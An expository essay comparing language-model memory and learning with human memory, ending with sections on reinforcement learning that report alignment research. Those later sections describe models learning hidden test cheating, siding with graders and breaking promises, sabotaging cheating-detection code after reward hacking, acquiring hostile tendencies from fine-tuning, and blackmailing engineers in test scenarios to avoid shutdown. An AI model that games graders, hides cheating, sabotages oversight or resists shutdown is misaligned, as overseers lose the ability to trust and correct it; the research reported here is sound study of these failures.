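The best-known description of what a language model keeps from its training text is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a picture, which computer scientists call lossy compression. Chiang describes a Xerox photocopier that in 2013 copied a floor plan and labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. To save space, the machine had stored one label and used it three times. Chiang argues that a chatbot's false statements are errors of the same kind, in which plausible material replaces lost detail.

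This explains well why a model can get a date wrong in a fluent sentence. But Chiang also writes that a user will never get an exact quotation, because the model doesn't store the words. *Harry Potter* is a counterexample. A JPEG compresses the whole picture by the same rules, whereas Llama 3.1 70B keeps a few books almost perfectly and hardly a sentence of many others.

Chiang's example of arithmetic shows a further limit of the comparison. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to store a calculator program, which can also answer new sums, whereas a JPEG can't produce a correct photograph of a place that nobody photographed. Chiang thought that GPT-3 had not learned the rules of arithmetic, since it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, but models have improved greatly since then. He also suggested that the comparison would no longer apply once models' output was as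 good as their input, and that companies' willingness to train new models on that output would be a sign of this. Microsoft has since used text generated by other models for a large share of Phi 4's training data.

The journalist Alex Reisner goes further in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), arguing that the research on books undermines the idea that models learn. On this view, a model stores information and looks it up, and is essentially a huge database of contexts and the tokens likely to follow them. Reisner is right that some models contain copies of some books, and that general claims such as OpenAI's that models don't store copies of what they learn from are false. But a database of contexts would have no entry for most prompts, and lookup wouldn't explain how Othello-GPT finds legal moves on boards that no game can reach. Finding copies in a model doesn't show that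 it hasn't learned, because it can memorise one text and learn a general rule from others.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who worked on the book study and has represented Meta and Stability AI, told Reisner he wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a copy or only instructions for making one. Huang and colleagues' results fit the second description better, but the technical difference is small, because a ZIP file is also a set of instructions for rebuilding a document.

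In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law professor Matthew Sag replies to Reisner and others that "compression" is technically accurate but thoroughly misleading. Computer scientists use the word for any compact description, including an abstract rule. Most people think of MP3s and JPEGs, which discard the same kinds of detail from every file and keep a close likeness. Language models memorise their training text much less evenly, so finding one book stored in a model doesn't show that the model has stored the others.

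Sag's reply agrees well with the measurements, except for his claim that, beyond generalities such as repetition, nobody can predict which works a model will keep. Prashanth and colleagues used the number of copies, the loss and similar properties to predict, more accurately than a simple baseline did, which passages Pythia would memorise. Predictions for whole books are probably harder.

Sag also writes that calling training "compression" tells us nothing about what a model keeps. The term can be more informative if researchers specify what the model compresses. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, who draw the MP3 comparison themselves, measure how much a model's activations reveal about the text it has just processed and how much they reveal about the text that follows. An ideal compressor would keep only what helps with prediction, so the ratio

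information about the following text / information about the preceding text

would be close to 1. During the training of OLMo-2 7B, the activations first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the preceding text that didn't help to predict it. Models closer to the ideal also tended to do better on standard tests. But this kind of compression applies to activations, so it can't settle how much of the training text remains in the weights.

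## Recall and forgetting: the comparison with human memory

Whether a model's memory resembles a person's depends on the kind of memory. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel, which hardly any person could do, but on its own it can't remember what a user told it yesterday.

### Three kinds of human memory

Working memory holds a small amount of information for immediate use, such as a phone number someone is about to dial. Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own life, such as a first day at school. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which most people know without remembering how they learned it. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972.

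Brain damage can affect one kind of memory and largely spare another. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and still had most of his general knowledge, but he formed almost no new memories of events. A chatbot without external storage is similar, since it has a context and fixed weights but keeps no record of its conversations.

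| Human memory | Nearest part of a language model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Context | The context can hold a whole book, and earlier words don't fade |
| Semantic | Weights | The weights also hold some texts almost word for word, and a model may recall a fact in only one direction |
| Episodic | Saved conversations and other external stores | Ordinary software keeps and finds the records, and the network only reads them |

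### Memory tests on people and models

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks, mostly adapted from classic psychology experiments. In the digit span test, participants see digits one at a time and then repeat them in order, with longer and longer lists until they fail. People repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat lists of up to 20. The models were also nearly perfect on the other tasks, which included retelling a story and finding routes on a memorised map.

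Telling the models to imitate a human participant didn't change their digit spans at all. Reminding them that people have limited memories and make mistakes brought only a few models closer to human scores. A more effective method was to take the digits away. The model wrote up to four short notes while it read, then answered from the notes alone. (Four is a common estimate of how many chunks of information a person can hold in mind.)

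Wang and colleagues calculated similarity by dividing the gap between the human and model score distributions by the possible range of scores, then subtracting the result from 1. If digit spans run from 0 to 20, people average 6.88 and a model always scores 20, the gap is (20 − 6.88)/20, or 0.66, and the similarity is 0.34. The notes raised the similarity by as much as 0.61, which would bring it to 0.95 in this example, close to a full match with the human scores.

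The models' mistakes still differed from people's. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, perhaps because someone who drops a digit puts all the later ones in the wrong place. The rate was 56% for models reminded of human limits and 94% for models working from notes. The reminded models often gave the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which looks more like a faked mistake than a lapse of memory. The models with notes tended to leave off the end of the list.

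The digit span comparison is also unfair to people, because the digits are still in a model's context when it answers. The test therefore mostly measures copying in models, rather than the working memory it measures in people. A person who could keep the list on the screen would score 20 as well.

Nelson Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models of the time used information at the beginning or end of a long context better than information in the middle. People similarly tend to recall the first and last items of a list best, though the causes may be quite different.

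### Too good a memory to predict reading

People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word in a text is. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word were better at predicting how long people would spend on it. From about 2022, the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that newer models remember too much to represent a human reader well.

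Part of a model's excess memory, compared with a human reader's, is in its weights. A model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, its surprisal is 0.15 bits. For a reader who would give it a probability of 0.01, the surprisal is 6.6 bits, so the model will predict far too little delay in reading the word.

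The context also gives models an advantage over people. When a passage appears a second time, models give its words probabilities near 1, while people recall it much less exactly. People also stumble over sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Models have only mild difficulty, possibly because they can keep several interpretations at once.

To support their argument, Oh and Linzen cite studies in which models fitted human reading times better if they had less training text or gave more weight to recent words. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes models whose access to earlier words faded with distance beyond the last ten tokens. Trained on 100 million words, these models reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones but were worse at predicting reading times. Weakening a model's memory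 therefore doesn't always improve its fit to human reading times, and how it is weakened seems to matter.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Information in the weights doesn't fade between conversations, but further training can destroy it. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it only on sums involving two. Within a few passes through the new sums, it got most of the old ones wrong.

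A network with two weights shows how new training can undo earlier learning. Suppose it predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, starts with both weights at 0, and first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Gradient descent takes the weights to (1, 1). The network then learns that (1, 0) should give 3. Only *w*₁ affects this output, so training takes the weights to (3, 1), and the network now gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

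The weights (3, −1) would give both correct answers, so the network could represent both facts. Gradient descent would have found these weights if the two examples had alternated. When the network trains on the new example alone, the loss doesn't penalize changes to the old answer.

People also confuse old material with new, but usually less severely than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners. After thorough practice on the second list, they could still recall about half of the original partners.

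In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation called the theory of complementary learning systems, which *Episodic looking* (2026) summarises. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns general regularities slowly. The hippocampus later replays these experiences to the neocortex, mixed in with other experience. This has the same effect as alternating the examples in the two-weight network. The theory fits Molaison's case, since he lost the fast system and kept much of what the slow one had already learned.

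Pretraining resembles the slow system, because engineers shuffle the corpus and a single batch can include French, chemistry and cookery. The risk of forgetting comes with later training on a narrower set. *DYNA* (2026) lists two common remedies: mixing old examples into the new data, and penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks. The system it proposes leaves the weights alone and puts new facts in an external store. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, instead built a network with a component modelled on the hippocampus. The network forgot substantially less than standard designs when trained on web text, Wikipedia and mathematics problems one after another.

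A model's performance on a task can drop even when the information it needs is still there. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Junhao Zheng and colleagues argue that new training often disrupts a model's ability to apply its knowledge to an old task but leaves much of that knowledge intact. Human forgetting can be similarly incomplete, since people usually relearn a forgotten language faster than they learned it the first time.

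### Do models have human forgetting curves?

Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human forgetting in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables and later timing how long he took to relearn them. Relearning took about 58% less time than the original learning after 20 minutes, 44% less after an hour, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. He forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

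*FOREVER* (2026) cites recent studies in which language models lost old abilities during further training in the same pattern as human forgetting, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the similarity is real, methods that help people remember might also help models. For example, *MSSR* (2026) repeats old training examples at growing intervals, as some students do with flashcards.

Researchers don't agree on the human curve they want models to match. *MSSR* describes it as exponential, meaning that the same fraction of what remains disappears in each equal period. That can't be right for Ebbinghaus's figures. If his savings had continued to shrink as they did between 20 minutes and an hour, less than 0.1% would have remained after a day. *Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning* (2025) uses a power function instead:

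R(t) = A(bt + 1)⁻ˢ

Here R is the share retained after time t, and A, b and S are constants fitted to the data. This function falls much more slowly in the long run.

It is also unclear what should count as time for a model. A file of weights sitting on a disk for a year loses nothing. Studies of models usually count training steps, but as *FOREVER* points out, some steps change the weights far more than others, so a forgetting curve can look steeper or flatter depending on the learning rate. In people, too, some forgetting comes from new experience rather than the passage of time. John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach found in 1924 that people forgot less over several hours of sleep than over the same time awake.

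Even if a model and a person forgot at similar rates, that would be weak evidence that they forget by the same mechanism. If some memories last an hour and others a month, the number remaining will fall quickly at first and then slowly, whatever stores them. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes an artificial memory store that reproduces the human rate of forgetting at some settings but hardly forgets at others. The store has time decay built in, so its results don't show that language models forget at a human rate.

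Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting as a Feature*, claim to have found striking parallels between forgetting in models and in people. But their experiments test a method for correcting low-confidence reasoning on standard questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They report no forgetting curves or human data, so the experiments don't support the claim.

### Facts that work in one direction

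Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, wording each fact 30 ways but always keeping the name and the description in the same order.

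| Order in training | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description that had appeared only after the name in its training data, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

The loss explains why this can happen. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, written p(B | A). The reverse question depends on p(A | B), which doesn't appear in the loss for that sentence. Bayes's rule connects the two,

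p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

but nothing forces a network to follow it. The result also counts against the idea that language models store only correlations. A correlation is the same in both directions, so a table of how often names and descriptions occur together would answer both questions.

A model can usually reverse a statement in its context, even if it doesn't reverse one it has only trained on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put the whole set of invented facts into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it got almost all the reversals right. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it got almost none. Fine-tuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger system, such as a hierarchy of animals, probably because other facts also pointed to the answer.

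People have a milder form of this trouble. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as the one they found in language models. Some statements also shouldn't be reversible. For example, all dogs are mammals, but not all mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid question.

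For real facts, the training text often contains both orders, which hides the problem. Even so, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33%. GPT-5 still had a gap, though a smaller one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original setting, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

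The reverse direction was no harder with multiple-choice questions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it. They compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. But the answer options could also explain the result. Suppose the question is which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. The model can start from "Oasis" and recall the fact in its original direction. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidate names to check.

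Changes to training can reduce the failure. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised success from near zero to 50% in a small model by changing its fine-tuning data. But a model that answers in both directions may have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learned to fill in hidden words in either half of a sentence. These models could answer some reverse questions, but only if training had included predicting the first name from the second. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other, though a nonlinear connection remains possible.

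### What an episodic memory would add

Rats that explore a maze when they aren't hungry may ignore the food in it, but once they are hungry they run straight to it. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rat learns something it has no use for until later. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is one case of neural networks' general weakness at latent learning, and that episodic memory could help.

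To test this, they trained small transformers on made-up relations and held back the reverse of 200 of them. An ordinary network scored close to zero on the reversed relations. Another network, with the relevant training document in its context along with irrelevant ones, did very well. It could reread the original statement and answer a question that nobody had in mind when it was trained. This suggests that the hippocampus has a use beyond protecting old knowledge from new.

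Retrieval helped much less when the training documents never showed a relation and its reverse together. The network then got only about 12% of the reversals right, apparently because it hadn't learned how to use what it retrieved. On a maze task like the rats', retrieval helped, but performance stayed well below perfect. The researchers also made sure that the documents supplied always included a relevant one, whereas a person or a real search system has to find the relevant memory or document first.

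### Remembering as rebuilding

Human and model memory are most alike in how they produce an answer. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after various delays. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. Readers replaced canoes with boats, and the ghosts often lost their role or disappeared. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a few remembered details and their general expectations, which he called a schema.

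Later experiments made the effect easier to measure. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of words that were all related to a word left off the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". People recalled the missing words 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another, often with confidence.

Language models also rebuild what they recall, even when they recite a passage exactly, as Huang and colleagues found. With ordinary facts, what a model has just written can help it recall more. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions that need no reasoning, and found that the models still answered more of them correctly when they wrote out reasoning first. Part of the gain came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with repetitions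 of "Let me think", its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the rest of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. A list of those facts alone recovered most of the improvement.

People do something similar when they try to remember a name by thinking about where they met the person. But when a model's reasoning included invented facts, its final answer was more likely to be invented too, much as a false detail in a witness's story can lead to others.

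The likeness has limits. A model can recite a long text far more exactly than Bartlett's readers could retell a short one. Retelling a story can change a person's later memory of it, while answering a question does not change a model's weights. A witness's account, however distorted, starts from an event the witness lived through, but a model has only text about events.

### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

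Developers and journalists usually call a model's invented answers hallucinations. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. The word suits an image program that detects a face in random dots, but it poorly describes a chatbot that invents a book title, because the chatbot has not misperceived anything.

Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient reports without intending to deceive. A patient with severe amnesia, asked about the weekend, may describe a trip that never happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he prefers this word for models' inventions, because people constantly do the same thing in milder form. Bartlett's work supports the comparison. In both cases, general expectations fill a gap with something plausible, and the result can sound just like a true memory.

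"Confabulation" also fits some of the descriptions that models generate of themselves. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers didn't match the method that researchers had traced. Similarly, patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres sometimes give a sensible but false reason for an action that the speaking hemisphere didn't start.

But "confabulation", the medical word, suggests a healthy memory that has broken down. A language model produces true and false answers by the same process, and an invented title may be the expected result of its training. The word can also suggest that the model sincerely believes its answer, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it does. Neither word suits a model that misreports a document in its context, because that is closer to misreading than to false memory.

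"Confabulation" is the better of the two terms for answers that a model produces from its weights, because it correctly implies that the problem is in recall. "Invented answer" is safer still, because it describes the output without implying a cause.

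## Teaching and reward: whether a network takes the intended lesson

Developers who want a model to invent fewer answers might say they are teaching it to be accurate. Suppose they give it one point for a right answer, and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Only the points affect the weights, so this training favours guessing even though the developers meant to encourage accuracy.

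"Teach" implies that the learner can see the point of an example. A child who watches a teacher add 27 and 15 usually realises that the lesson is about carrying, not those two numbers. "Reward" and "punish" imply that the learner wants one outcome and dislikes the other, as a dog wants a biscuit and dislikes a scolding. The procedure that trains a network doesn't require the network to see the point of an example, or to want or dislike any outcome.

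### What a reward does to the weights

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. The basic method, called policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, and ∇ for the gradient. x is the prompt, y is the response the model wrote, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave that response. R is the reward, b is a baseline (often the average reward for the same prompt), and E is an average over many prompts and responses.

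The term ∇ log π(y | x) gives the direction to move the weights to make the response more probable. Pretraining would move them the same way if the response were in its corpus. The factor R − b determines how far they move, and a negative value reverses the direction. The reward is therefore a multiplier in the update. The model doesn't receive it as a dog receives a biscuit, and the number usually doesn't appear in its context.

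Roughly, the update strengthens whatever computation produced the response. In the simplest version, every token in the response gets the same multiplier. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right answer, the update makes both mistakes more likely. It can also strengthen parts of the network that raised the probability of the same tokens but weren't needed to produce them.

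"Punishment" is the same update with R − b below zero, and it can have surprising effects. Suppose a coding model has three possible responses to a task it can't do. It cheats openly, and the grader gives this a reward one point below the baseline. At a learning rate of 1, the raw scores that feed into softmax change as follows.

| Response | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
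|---|---|---|---|
| Admit failure | 10% | +0.1 | 11% |
| Cheat openly | 50% | −0.5 | 30% |
| Cheat in a hidden way | 40% | +0.4 | 59% |

The update raises the raw score of each other response in proportion to its existing probability, so hidden cheating gets most of the increase. A scolded child may also start to hide things for fear of another scolding, but the network's shift toward hidden cheating does not depend on fear and happens because the grader misses it.

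### Whether a trained model aims at reward

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained model aims at. Imagine a robot whose makers press a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that lead to the reward are about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen those. They strengthen computations about the button only if these have already helped to produce a reward. Even if the robot later finds out how the button works, it would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in bins.

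Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" and checking whether the usual conclusion still seems obvious. He argued that without the word "reward", it is harder to justify singling out particular guesses about what a model will pursue. In 2024 he extended the complaint to other suggestive names in AI safety research, following McDermott's criticism of "wishful mnemonics".

Turner answered the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward by comparing training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants even though most people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it in training, such as a full bin. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the behaviour that maximises reward, but only if it tries every action often enough. No real system does that, just as sensible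 people don't try every drug to find out how rewarding it is.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the training algorithm with the model it produces. The algorithm is designed to raise average reward, but the model may have any aim that happened to coincide with high scores, or no clear aim.

The rubbish robot is also a poor guide to language models in one respect, because it starts out knowing nothing about rewards. A language model has already trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward if they are present from the start.

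The speed at which training reinforces such thoughts depends heavily on how often they occur at the start. Suppose a model can either reason about its grader, which earns the reward 90% of the time, or just do the task, which earns it 60% of the time. If the learning rate is 1 and each update takes its average value, a model that starts out reasoning about the grader in 1% of its responses will do so in half of its responses after about 180 updates. Starting from 0.01%, it takes about 16,700 updates to reach half, and starting from zero, it never does.

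### A test of reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this development in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader's rewards conflicted with the developers' intentions. They didn't state this in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

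Instead, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One set described OpenAI's grader as favouring double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership as preferring single ones. They trained one copy of the model on this set and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model's code tends to match the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

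The documents had to describe both preferences. In early trials where they described only one, models inferred that everyone else shared it. For example, when the documents described a style required by EU law, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership wanted that style too.

To check their method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, then tried to identify which was which. The method worked for all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

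They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. Its behavior changed much less in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law, so it wasn't simply getting better at following whatever it had read.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could not finish its coding task without it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

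| Stage of training | Promises broken, if the grader rewards finished tasks | Promises broken, if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early model and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late model often stated its choice explicitly in its reasoning. Its 87% rate of broken promises was close to its rate before it trained on any of the documents, so the large change came from the model becoming much more honest when it believed the grader rewards honesty.

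Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so if another model shows no reward-seeking, poor documents might be the reason. Still, the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behavior depend on what it thinks its grader rewards.

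The experiment is weaker evidence that models value reward for its own sake. The definition deliberately includes models that please the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to their weights. In the honesty test, breaking the promise also finished the task, so a model that cared about finishing tasks had a reason to break it apart from reward. Turner's stricter criterion requires a reward optimiser to reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, and this experiment didn't offer that choice.

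His account of the update is compatible with the o3 results. Each update can only strengthen computations, but in a model that already has the concept of a grader, some of those computations may be about the grader. The results do undermine the reassuring conclusion that a model trained to write code will care only about code.

### Insecure code and permission to cheat

Fine-tuning on examples can also have effects that the examples don't suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers that contained security flaws undisclosed to the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set, while the original model almost never did.

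*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The answers in the class version contained the same kind of flaws, so the difference in outcome must come from the requests.

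A likely explanation is that training lowers the loss by making flawed code more probable after an ordinary request, and one way to do this is to strengthen a general tendency to harm the user. Text from the internet already links that tendency to many other kinds of bad behaviour. If the user asked for the flaws, the code is a helpful answer, and strengthening the tendency would do much less to lower the loss.

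Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it in real training environments where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

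The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour in other situations was 75% to 90% lower.

Changing the prompt changes x in the policy-gradient formula. The update then makes cheating more probable after a prompt that allows it, rather than after one that implicitly forbids it, so it doesn't necessarily strengthen a disregard for what people want. But Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behaviour.

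### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told the model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, its answer was the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

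Harmful tendencies passed through numbers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But the effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. It also didn't occur when a model had the lists only in its context. If the lists contained a hidden message about owls, a different model should have been able to pick it up, so the signal must depend on something the two models share.

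A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its score for a certain number is *w*₁ + *w*₂, its score for owls is *w*₂, and both weights start at 0. Training the first copy to favor owls raises *w*₂ to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The second copy trains only to match that number score. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally until they reach 0.5, so its owl score also rises to 0.5.

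If the second network instead computed its owl score as *w*₁ − *w*₂, the same training would leave that score at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result about two models that start from the same weights, one of which is then changed. If the other model takes a small enough training step towards imitating the changed model's output, on any input, its weights can't move away from the changed model's.

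### Reasons, stories and drill

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training models not to behave like this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers began with what a teacher would call drill, training the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the tests. In every one, the AI resisted temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then made a version in which the AI explained its ethical reasons more fully, and finally a much smaller set in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

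| Further training | Tokens of training text | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with fuller reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice set matched the best result from training on the test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 of the text, even though the AI in its examples never faced temptation itself. It also produced the best overall score on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios mostly improved scores on the tests they resembled, which is harmful if developers then rely on those tests to find problems.

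A model rewrote each answer in the advice set to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour in the tests was 19%, barely below the starting rate. The rewriting presumably changed more than the reasons the answers gave, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

Training on stories also helped. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude was treating the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as science fiction usually does. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was aimed at blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They don't know which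 features of the stories were necessary.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more cleanly that the same examples can support different lessons. The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

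The same method reduced harmful behaviour in tests like those used on Claude. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 68% to 5% after training on documents about the intended principles and then on examples. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered it only to 48%. In another model, however, training on many more examples with reasoning eventually worked about as well.

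Li and colleagues also compared bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions improved behaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. This happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations, again in Qwen2.5-32B.

These successes don't show that the problem is solved. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The good results from advice and stories also come from a limited range of tests.

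By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the researchers already knew how to measure every fault they checked for. Training that passes these checks can still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

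### Where a teacher's instincts help

Some of these results would be familiar to a schoolteacher. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd had boys throw darts at a target under water, after explaining to one group how water bends light. The explanation made no difference at first, but when Judd moved the target to a different depth, the boys who had heard it adapted much better. In the advice experiment too, the benefit of explanation was clearest when conditions changed. Teachers also know that drilling pupils on past papers can raise marks without improving much else, and that what pupils already believe affects what they learn from an example.

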